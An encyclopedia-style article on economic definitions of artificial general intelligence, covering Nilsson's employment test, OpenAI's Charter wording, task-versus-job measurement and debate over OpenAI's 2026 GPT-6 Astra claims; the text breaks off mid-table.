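# Economic definitions of AGI and transformative AI

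## Why general AI is defined by work, and the terms this needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above roughly the human level, but researchers and companies have never settled on one definition. Some definitions are economic, and under these a system counts as general once it can do enough of the jobs that people do, outperform people at enough paid work, or earn enough profit. Transformative AI, a related term, means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and some authors measure that change by the growth of the world economy. The wording has had practical consequences. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put an economic definition of AGI into its 2018 Charter, and for several years its agreement with Microsoft made some of the two companies' rights depend on whether AGI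 had arrived.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Economists studying the United States saw no comparable break in the economy. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment that summer. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged AI's effects on the labour market and aggregate productivity small so far, though they had done most of their analysis by June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, also saw no economy-wide loss of jobs, but they reported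 that the AI employment gap for young workers had grown to 19%.

Brockman and the economists don't necessarily contradict each other, because he was describing what a system can do and they were measuring changes in employment and output. If AGI means an ability, a company can build it before any office changes its staffing, but if it means a changed economy, it had not arrived by that summer, however capable the newest system was.

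### Why people reach for the economy

The older approach defines general AI by intelligence, which has many competing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint on how to judge claims about AGI, cites a survey from some twenty years ago that had already gathered more than seventy. Some recent proposals measure performance across many tasks, while others measure a profile of scores on a battery of psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns a new skill. The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

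Defining general AI by the work it can do avoids the dispute over what intelligence is. A firm can judge whether a machine is able to keep its accounts by the standard it already applies to a clerk's work. If the machine meets that standard, the clerk could lose the job, whether or not the machine understands what an invoice is. Paid work also includes tasks as different as wiring houses, teaching children, arguing cases and nursing the sick, so a system able to do most of it would be general in a fairly ordinary sense of the word.

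Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "human-level" might mean the level of the best person at a task, a person picked at random, or some average. A labour market suggests comparing the machine with the person the employer would otherwise hire. However, Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' own definitions political instruments that direct attention to particular capabilities and legitimise the companies' business models.

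Finally, governments have already counted and priced most paid work, while nobody has a comparable census of the things that intelligence can do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage estimates for about 830 occupations. Its May 2026 release gives 757,220 electricians and 670,090 carpenters.

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the fullest American catalogue of what workers do. This free public database, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 1,016 occupational titles and holds collected data on 923 of them. It links more than 19,000 task statements to over 2,000 "detailed work activities", which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. A researcher can therefore compare a bookkeeper with a laboratory technician at different levels of detail. Each profile also records working conditions and worker characteristics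 such as knowledge, skills and abilities. New data are added every quarter.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

For example, O*NET OnLine lists 28 tasks for one large office occupation, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

A task is a unit of work, such as reconciling a firm's records with its bank's. A job is the bundle of tasks one person does. For example, an accounts payable clerk at a particular hospital matches invoices to orders, prepares payments and answers the telephone. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as "Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks", which includes people with the job titles account clerk, accounting technician and accounts receivable specialist.

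These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Suppose a machine can do 20 of the 28 tasks on the list, which includes banking cash and cheques and general office work such as filing. It can then do 71% of the tasks, but it cannot do any clerk's whole job if every job includes at least one of the other eight. The share of *tasks* that AI can do may therefore be far from the share of *jobs* it can do, even when both are based on the same test results.

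Official usage can add to the confusion. When labour statisticians report a number of jobs, they usually mean filled positions, but the database's managers say it covers more than 55,000 "jobs". They must mean kinds of job, since this one occupation employs well over a million people.

### From wages to world output

The wage bill for a class of work is its total pay, or the number of workers times their average pay. Wagedex's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks Salary*, which republishes the Bureau's data for May 2025, lists 1,373,680 jobs at a mean of $53,560 a year, so the wage bill for the occupation is about $73.6 billion. This figure excludes overtime pay and the self-employed, whom the survey does not count.

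An earlier page from the Bureau of Labor Statistics has 1,501,910 of these clerks at a mean of $49,580, which comes to about $74.5 billion. Between the two sets of figures the number of clerks fell by 8.5% and the wage bill by only about 1%, because average pay rose. So the occupation shrank noticeably or hardly at all, depending on whether one counts heads or dollars. (The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.)

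Wages are usually available for occupations but not for individual tasks. The database page gives a median wage for the clerks but no price for reconciling a bank statement. Anyone estimating what share of work AI can do *by value* therefore has to decide how to divide each occupation's wages among its tasks, for example equally or in proportion to the hours spent on each.

Value added is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses to produce it. A bookkeeping firm that bills its clients $1 million a year and spends $300,000 on rent, software and other supplies adds $700,000, which it uses to pay its staff and owners. If the firm dismisses some of its clerks and pays an AI company $200,000 a year to do their work, its value added drops to $500,000. If the AI company buys nothing extra to provide the service, its value added rises by $200,000. The total across the two companies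 is still $700,000, though less of it goes to clerks' wages.

Gross world product, or GWP, is the market value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the loaf for $5, the loaf adds $5 to GWP, not $8. The value added at each stage, $1 by the farmer, $1 by the miller and $3 by the baker, also sums to $5. Economic growth is the yearly percentage change in a total like this after removing the effect of inflation. For example, a rise from $100 trillion to $103 trillion in a year at constant prices is growth of 3%. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, is not counted in GWP or in any wage bill.

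### What AI could do and what it has done

Economic definitions of AI differ most on whether capability is enough. A system meets a capability definition if it could do what the definition specifies, even if nobody uses it that way, whereas AI meets an effect definition only once it has changed the world in the specified way.

In the bookkeeping example, suppose that researchers give a system a year of invoices, bank statements and payroll records from each of several hundred firms, and it returns ledgers, tax forms and trial balances that auditors accept as readily as a clerk's. The system can then do the paper side of bookkeeping, so it would meet a capability definition confined to that work on the day the results came in, even though no clerk had yet lost a job. To apply an effect definition, the researchers would have to measure how many firms have machines keeping their books, how many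 clerks remain in work, or how much a set of accounts now costs.

Even when an AI system can do a task, firms have to hear of it, trust it, connect it to their records and satisfy their auditors before they use it. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) reports that Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consultancy Accenture, estimated that AI could automate or augment 41% of all work tasks, but that firms were in no hurry to automate. The 41% is a loose measure of capability because "augment" includes tasks that a person still does with AI's help.

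The two kinds of definition also call for different evidence. Researchers can test a capability before a product is on sale, but effects show up in official statistics, which come late. The Bureau's wage figures for May 2025, for example, appeared in May 2026. The statistics also don't show why a change happened. The drop of about 128,000 clerks between the two sets of figures above could have happened because software took over the work, because firms sent it abroad, or because they gave their staff different titles.

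The effect is not simply the capability plus a delay, because it can occur without a general system. Separate programs for payroll, invoice matching and tax filing could together replace a whole bookkeeping department, although none of them could do anything else. Bookkeepers have also long used machines, and the occupation's 28 tasks include operating accounting software and ten-key calculators. Anyone who defines a threshold by the bookkeeping that machines *do* must therefore say how much a clerk operating them may still do.

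The word "could" also needs defining. A system might be able to keep a firm's books only if an accountant checks every page, or only at ten times a clerk's salary. Some capability definitions include a condition on cost or human help, while others include neither.

### The definitions side by side

Seven economic definitions are influential enough to be worth comparing. The oldest is the employment test, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. The most recent is a hiring test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI.

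| Definition | What is measured | How much is enough | Capability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | The fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably | The fraction serves as a scale of progress | Capability |
| OpenAI's Charter | Performance against humans at economically valuable work | Better than humans at "most" of it, by highly autonomous systems | Capability, on the usual reading |
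| Profit threshold (Microsoft and OpenAI, no longer in force) | Profit from OpenAI's systems | $100 billion, according to press accounts of leaked documents | Depends on whether the systems must earn the profit or only be able to |
| Transformative AI | The size of the change that AI brings about | As large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | Effect |
| Growth rate | Yearly growth of gross world product | A rate far above today's; authors choose different figures | Effect |
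| Expert surveys ("high-level machine intelligence") | Performance and cost against human workers | In one common wording, unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Capability |
| Hiring test | Jobs for which an employer would hire the AI, weighted by money | 50% | Capability, shown in a real hiring decision |

Mann calls a system "transformative AI" if it passes his test for half of the money-weighted jobs. His threshold has little in common with the one in the fourth row except the name. A system could meet his threshold in trials without the economy changing much.

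The terms "most", "50%" and "every" in the third column are not directly comparable, because the definitions measure shares of different totals. Such a total is usually called the denominator, meaning the whole body of work of which AI is supposed to perform a part. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 clerks earn $40,000 each and 40 engineers earn $120,000 each. Suppose a machine can do everything the clerks do and nothing the engineers do. It can do 60% of the jobs, but the clerks earn only $2.4 million of the $7.2 million total, so it can do only a third of the work as measured by wages. The machine can therefore do most of the work if we count jobs, but it falls well short of Mann's 50% if we apply that threshold to wages.

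## Nilsson's employment test: counting the jobs machines can do

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of AI's founding researchers, was writing about machines and employment long before he proposed his test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil because it could do work that requires reasoning, judgment and perception. He thought this ability was underrated by people who expected AI to be like earlier automation, which might move workers between jobs but would not lower the total number. He was cheerful about the prospect because he believed most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present job, and so ought to welcome machines that do it for them.

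Twenty-one years later he used jobs to define the goal of the whole field. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", written for the 25th anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine passes the Turing test if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. In the same issue, Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005) reported the complaint that Turing's test relies too heavily on language and has no grounding in the physical world. The employment test is less open to that complaint, since jobs such as roofing require physical work. It also removes the element of deception. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson cared only whether a machine could do the useful things that people do, not whether it could fool people into thinking it human.

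To pass Nilsson's employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. Short of that, the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs "acceptably performed by machines". If machines could acceptably do 300 of the 1,500 jobs on a list, they would score 20%.

Nilsson illustrated the idea with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a government website for vacancies. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture to Stanford students, Nilsson (2008) showed the same sample and said the full list had more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Roughly half the jobs in the sample require manual work.

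Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that "humans do all of those things".

Humans do all the jobs in Nilsson's test between them, but no one person does more than a few. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the test a bit "unfair" because probably no single person could qualify for every job on a long list. It also suggested that an unusually able person with a lifetime to train for each job might qualify for nearly all of them, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. On this view, the machine's speed of learning justifies comparing it with a whole workforce.

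Nilsson did not set an exact passing score for the test. He wrote in one place of "many" of the things humans can do and in another of "most" of the tasks they do for pay. When an interviewer later asked him for a forecast, he took the threshold to be around 80% of jobs, done at least as well as humans do them, and gave a 50% chance that machines would reach it by 2050.

Nilsson's employment test is a capability definition, since machines need only be able to automate the jobs, not actually hold them. His first wording could suggest that they must hold them, but he clarified this later in the article, as MIRI noted. He required only the capability partly because he thought many of today's jobs would probably disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

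### One system that can learn any job

Nilsson also required that the systems be teachable, which the fraction of jobs they can do does not measure. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as rejecting the automation of work by building one special-purpose system after another. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. He advised starting with a system that has minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. In his lecture he traced this approach to Alan Turing, who had suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

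Suppose that 22 engineering teams each take one job title from the sample and build a machine that does only that job, and does it well. The score is then 100%, because machines can do all 22 jobs. If an employer later advertises for a florist, none of the 22 machines can do the work, whereas an educable system could be trained for it.

The gap comes from the logic of Nilsson's claim that human-level AI would *imply* that most paid tasks could be automated. The converse, that automating most paid tasks requires human-level AI, does not follow, because there may be another way to do it, such as the 22 machines. *Generative AI vs. AGI* nevertheless describes his view as a version of the converse, in which we should credit an AI with general intelligence once it has made humans obsolete in most practical things. That inference is much safer if the AI is one system that learned the jobs.

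Requiring a single machine to do all the work would not help. In his lecture, Nilsson quotes Turing's observation that one universal computer can replace any number of special-purpose machines, provided that someone programs it for each job. The 22 teams could easily meet the requirement by loading their software onto one computer. It matters more whether people have to program the machine for each new job.

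Adams and colleagues made this part of their first requirement for a general system, that new tasks do not require reprogramming. The system may change its own structure, even dramatically, but its programmers may not change it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, failed this requirement because it could not apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. So did IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram it and people would have had to score the relevant data. The group likened this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

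A tester could make the score measure educability by keeping the list of jobs secret. The developers would hand over a finished system, the tester would draw jobs at random, and the system would get the same manuals, supervision and practice as a new employee. The 22 narrow machines would then score close to zero on any long list.

### Turning the proposal into a measurement

The test requires a list of jobs. America's Job Bank closed in 2007, and the natural substitute is O*NET's list of occupations. The list also has to stay fixed. Suppose machines can do 6 of 22 jobs, or 27%. If two of those six disappear because machines have taken them over, and the list's maintainers delete them, the score drops to 4 of 20, or 20%, even though no machine has become less capable. A fixed list prevents this, but over time more of its jobs become obsolete, and it omits the new jobs people have moved into.

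Jobs can also disappear from a list of occupations even though no machine can do them. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2024) gives the example of self-service checkouts, which shift work from paid employees to unpaid customers. Casilli also describes the easily overlooked work of people who label images and filter data for AI companies, often for very little money. If a machine needs ongoing help of this kind to do a job, a strict tester would hesitate to say that the machine does it.

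Someone must judge whether a machine does a job "acceptably". MIRI proposed a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. Exams are cheap and repeatable, but examiners designed them for people. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers human ability tests fundamentally unsuited to judging whether a machine can replace a person. Psychologists developed these tests to predict how people will differ in learning and job performance, so they had little reason to include abilities that every candidate has. Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, adds that AI systems have weaknesses quite unlike any seen in people. Driving tests don't check for weaknesses such as failing to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

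A second option is to estimate from records of AI systems in use. *Working with AI* (2025) gives a language model a conversation between a person and a chatbot, along with one of O*NET's intermediate work activities. The model estimates what fraction of that activity, across all the occupations that involve it, the chatbot could perform with the ability shown in the conversation. This method can cover a lot of work quickly, but the estimates come from an AI system, and they measure a share of activities, which, like a share of tasks, is not a share of jobs.

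Nilsson's fraction also counts each job title once, so the geographers on his list count as much as the retail salespeople, who are far more numerous, unless the tester weights titles by number of workers or by wages.

The test also has to account for training. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, noted that some jobs in the sample need years of specialised experience, while others are open to almost anyone. Nobody expects a new lodging manager to know the hotel's suppliers on the first day, so it would be odd to expect a machine to know them. But training a machine can be hard to distinguish from the reprogramming that Adams and colleagues ruled out. If a hotel's staff explain their booking rules to a system and it retains them, they have taught it. If its developer collects a million hotel records and spends a month retraining the model on them, it is much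 less clear whether that counts as teaching or reprogramming. A tester would have to draw the line somewhere between these two cases.

### Scoring Nilsson's sample

The 22 jobs show most clearly how much these choices matter. The scores below are illustrative and based on judgment about the systems of autumn 2026, not on trials of each job.

The evidence for the physical jobs is especially indirect. For example, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) rates how closely 52 human work abilities in O*NET relate to 16 capabilities of robots. Spatial orientation scores 11.75 out of 16 and deductive reasoning 5.75. These ratings show which abilities are related to robotics, but not that a robot can work a shift as a dishwasher.

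On the lenient reading, a job counts if machines of any kind can do most of it acceptably, with a person checking the results and doing the rest. On the strict reading, one general system must do the whole job without help, after no more training than a new employee would get.

| Jobs in Nilsson's sample | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | Yes | Yes |
| Computer programmer | Yes | Doubtful |
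| Paralegal; financial examiner; geographer; receptionist; meeting and convention planner; procurement and sales engineer; marriage and family counselor | Yes | No |
| Engine and other machine assembler; hand packer and packager | Yes, with purpose-built robots | No |
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; library assistant; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; dishwasher; home health aide; small engine repairer; lodging manager; tour guide and escort; security guard; retail salesperson | No | No |

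The lenient score is 11 out of 22, or 50%. The strict score is 1 out of 22, or 5%, rising to 9% if we count the programmer. Excluding purpose-built robots, in the spirit of Nilsson's second demand, lowers the lenient score to 41%.

Several of these entries are debatable. The counselor is probably the most generous "yes", since a system that can hold the conversation may still lack the couple's trust. A receptionist's work is mostly calls and bookings, but someone has to sign for parcels, so on the strict reading a machine can't do the job. Appliances have washed dishes for decades, and human dishwashers now do the scraping, loading and carrying that the appliances can't.

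Under the lenient reading, most of the jobs marked "no" involve handling things or looking after people in person. If the list included only desk work, the same machines would get a lenient score close to 100%.

### How other researchers took it up

Adams and colleagues met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap to AGI. They concluded that human intelligence is too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, and that a pragmatic high-level goal was the best they could agree on. They took Nilsson's statement about paid tasks as an example of such a goal. However, they based their milestones on human mental development from birth to adulthood rather than on jobs, presumably because a list of jobs gives little guidance on what to build first.

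MIRI ranked four tests by apparent difficulty. The easiest was a version of the Turing test in which a program has to fool half the judges over 30 minutes. Next came the coffee test, in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee, and then the robot college student test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. Nilsson's test was the most demanding, and MIRI's author leaned towards it as a working definition.

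That ranking holds for a full pass. The Foresight Institute had already observed that a housekeeping cleaner's job includes everything in the coffee test and more. In *AI: how close are we?*, written when the PR2 was a leading research robot, the institute doubted that any existing machine could come near the coffee test, "much less the full Nilsson Test". The ranking fails for a partial score, because a system with no body cannot make coffee but can do nine of the 22 jobs on the lenient reading above.

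The wording changed as the test spread. MIRI's condensed quotation requires the potential to automate "economically important jobs" completely, and later expert surveys used their own definitions, which also compare machines with human workers. By July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* required only that a machine perform *an* economically important job. A program that only proofreads might meet that requirement, though Deep Blue's successors would not.

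## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and explains AGI in passing as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is higher than Nilsson's in one respect, because it requires machines to do the work better than people rather than just acceptably.

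The rest of the charter depends on this definition. AGI appears twelve times in about a page, and OpenAI's main commitments all concern it. The company promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else achieve AGI.

OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

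Applying that trigger requires forecasting when a rival's systems will meet the definition, so a vague definition makes the promise vague too. Suppose a careful rival has a 70% chance of building, within two years, systems that beat office staff at most computer work, but only a 10% chance of building systems that beat people at most work of every kind, including nursing and plumbing. OpenAI should already be helping the rival if the first achievement counts as AGI, but it can keep competing, perhaps for many years, if only the second counts.

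The charter does not specify who decides whether AGI has been achieved. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reported that OpenAI later gave that role to its board. The board's decision mattered commercially because Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. The charter's one hint about how to decide is that OpenAI expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", so a large effect on society could not by itself show that AGI had arrived. This fits the usual reading of the charter's definition of AGI as one based on capability.

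### Reading the phrase part by part

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that waits for a person to dictate each step, but some supervision may still be allowed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adopts the less demanding reading, in which the system only has to work without a human directing every action. A person can still set the goal, answer questions and check the result. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is meant to work like this. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps in its instructions from context and asks when a missing detail could materially affect the outcome. Asking such questions should not disqualify it, since a sensible new employee does the same.

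On the stricter reading, nobody checks the work before it goes out. A tester would have to decide how long the tasks last, how often a person may step in, and whether to count that person's time. Suppose an accountant needs an hour to prepare a tax return alone, but only ten minutes to correct one that a machine has drafted. Each return now takes a sixth of the accountant's time, but this shows only that the accountant and the machine together outperform the accountant alone, because some of the returns would be wrong without the corrections.

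OpenAI intends to keep its systems under some human supervision. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called human judgment, oversight and control "absolutely critical to maintain, and to maintain forever". If the company keeps to this, its systems could meet the harder reading only in the sense of being able to work unsupervised, because people would still be supervising them.

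The plural "systems" is ambiguous. It could mean that for most kinds of work, some system outperforms people, or that a single system outperforms people at most kinds of work. The first is much easier to achieve, since a large enough collection of narrow machines would meet it, as with Nilsson's 22 jobs. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". That suggests the second reading, although he was explaining why the company had brought its consumer and business products together.

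A tester also has to decide what counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents in unfamiliar game-like environments without giving them instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard points out that both setups used the same model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) mentions a larger jump, from roughly 30% to 100%, when Nvidia added memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The definition is easier to meet if such additions count.

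"Outperform" leaves open which humans the machine has to beat. The average person cannot draft a patent or set a broken leg, so a machine that does either badly may still outperform the average person. Outperforming a typical professional is harder, and outperforming the best in the field is harder still. The ARC-AGI-3 figures show how much the choice of comparison can matter even on one test. TechRepublic puts the average human tester at 48%, while Business Standard says that human testers solve essentially all the environments. If those figures are comparable, Astra's 62.7% beats the average tester but falls well short of what the testers can do collectively.

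Whether AI outperforms humans also depends on what is compared. Speed is the lowest bar, because software has been faster than clerks for decades. At the Astra launch, Brockman said the model works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He also argued that customers should look at the price of a completed task. OpenAI says Astra does software engineering tasks for about 57% less than its predecessor, but that figure doesn't compare Astra with a human engineer.

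A system can also do better than a human on cost but worse on quality. Suppose a clerk processes insurance claims at $40 each and gets 95 out of 100 right, while a system costs $2 per claim and gets 80 right. A tester can combine the two measures by adding the average cost of fixing mistakes to the cost of each claim. If a mistake costs $100, the average claim costs $45 with the clerk ($40 plus 5% of $100) and $22 with the system ($2 plus 20% of $100). If a mistake costs $500, the averages are $65 with the clerk and $102 with the system. The system outperforms the clerk only if a mistake costs less than about $253, so the tester would need to know what mistakes cost the business as well as the test scores.

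"Most" strictly means more than half, but people often use it to mean something closer to nearly all. Nilsson settled on 80% when an interviewer pressed him. The tester also has to choose whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, wages or something else.

"Economically valuable work", taken literally, includes roofing and nursing as well as accounting. Many readers take it to mean only "cognitive work" or "work on a computer", though OpenAI wrote neither, and this narrower reading makes the definition far easier to meet. Under the literal reading, suppose computer work is a share *c* of all economically valuable work, and a system outperforms people at a share *s* of the computer work and at nothing else. It then outperforms them at *c* × *s* of all work, which has to be more than 0.5 to count as "most". If *c* is 60%, *s* has to be above 83%. If *c* is 50% or less, no system confined to computer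 work can qualify.

Even if each of the five parts had only an easier and a harder reading, the definition could be read in 32 ways. Two people could both quote the charter correctly and still disagree about whether AGI is near or decades away.

### What the definition has in its favour

A tester could resolve most of these ambiguities by choosing an interpretation and announcing it in advance. Like Nilsson's test, the charter's definition avoids the dispute over what intelligence is.

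Without the charter's requirement of autonomy, a set of excellent tools might have qualified as AGI while people still did all the work of using them. A spreadsheet, for example, outperforms every human at adding columns of figures, but somebody has to decide what to add and notice when the answer is absurd. Autonomy also matters for safety, because nobody reviews each action of an autonomous system before it happens. Fried quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, telling reporters at the Astra launch that when models can do more autonomously "we have to be able to trust them more".

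Outsiders can use the definition to check OpenAI's claims. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, and called the omission odd given how the company defines AGI. The objection would be much weaker against a company that had promised only something "smarter than humans".

OpenAI has a definition of AGI, however loose, and critics can ask for evidence on each part of it. By contrast, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, replied that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

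### How the wording drifted

In a later text on preparing for AGI, written after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI departed from its charter's definition and described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description leaves out work, autonomy and the word "most", and it brings back the problem of defining "smarter". A system could also meet one definition without meeting the other. A fast, cheap system might outperform people at most paperwork without being smarter than they are, while a system smarter than any living scientist might fail at most paid work because it could not do physical tasks.

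In the same text, OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and cited the charter's clause on assisting other organisations. The promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI therefore still stood, but it was no longer clear what counted as AGI.

In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale. As Goldman describes it, Level 1 is conversational chatbots, Level 2 is human-level problem solving, Level 3 is agents that can take actions, Level 4 is AI that aids invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Executives reportedly placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

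The list does not include AGI, and the charter definition does not match any one level. To meet the definition, a system would need at least the abilities of a Level 3 agent. But a system could reach Level 5 by running a software company without outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system could also outperform individual workers in most occupations and still be bad at running an organisation.

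Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast quoted by Windows Central, he said "we never defined that", which is hard to reconcile with the charter. He suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence, which he proposed defining as a system that can do a better job than any person as President of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory. This definition is still based on jobs, but it names three instead of referring to "most" work, and it requires the system to outperform even the best human.

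*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, repeated the mission but left out the explanation of AGI that had followed it in the 2018 charter. The term "AGI" occurs only twice, though Altman also writes of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He replaces the promise to stop competing with a rival with a much weaker commitment, saying he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had rhetorically defused AGI and turned its attention to what AI is already doing to society. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) also restates the mission without the charter's explanation of AGI.

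Press reports have also varied the definition. Forlini writes that OpenAI's old definition covered "all" economically valuable work, done "as well as or better than" humans, which widens the range of work required but lowers the standard of performance. Hindustan Times quotes the charter without the word "highly", which would include systems that need more supervision. Mint's *How OpenAI’s Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* describes AGI as performing a broad range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level, which leaves out physical work, autonomy and any connection with pay.

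"Cognitive" is probably no more exact than "economically valuable". Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's warning that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in "massively different ways".

After the Astra launch, OpenAI moved further away from measuring AI by the work it can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is about superintelligence, and proposes shared safety standards with thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Developers can calculate it precisely, unlike performance at "most economically valuable work", but an employer cannot tell from a perplexity score whether a model can do a job.

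### The claim of September 2026

TechRepublic quotes Brockman as saying at the Astra briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide for themselves whether the model qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He also expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

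When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, its president, replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site. Business Standard confirms that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, so Brockman was giving his personal opinion rather than declaring AGI on the company's behalf.

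In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", and Siegler thought Brockman was using it as marketing.

That is a little harsh, because Brockman had described his own standard earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as being "70 to 80% there" and expecting AI that could handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. His standard is narrower than the charter's because it covers only computer tasks, but it requires AI to handle a larger share of them, "almost any" rather than "most".

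If AGI is a "mission concept", the natural place to look for its meaning is OpenAI's charter, which set out the mission. Business Standard reports three results that bear on the charter's wording. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps.

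None of these percentages is a share of the world's work. A score of 59.3% on office tasks does not mean that Astra outperforms people at 59.3% of office work, because that would depend on how well people do the same tasks and how closely the tasks resemble real jobs. Whether Astra meets the charter definition therefore depends heavily on how one reads it:

| Part of the definition | Astra could qualify if | Astra falls short if |
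|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous" | A person may set the goal and check the result | It must finish long workflows reliably with nobody checking |
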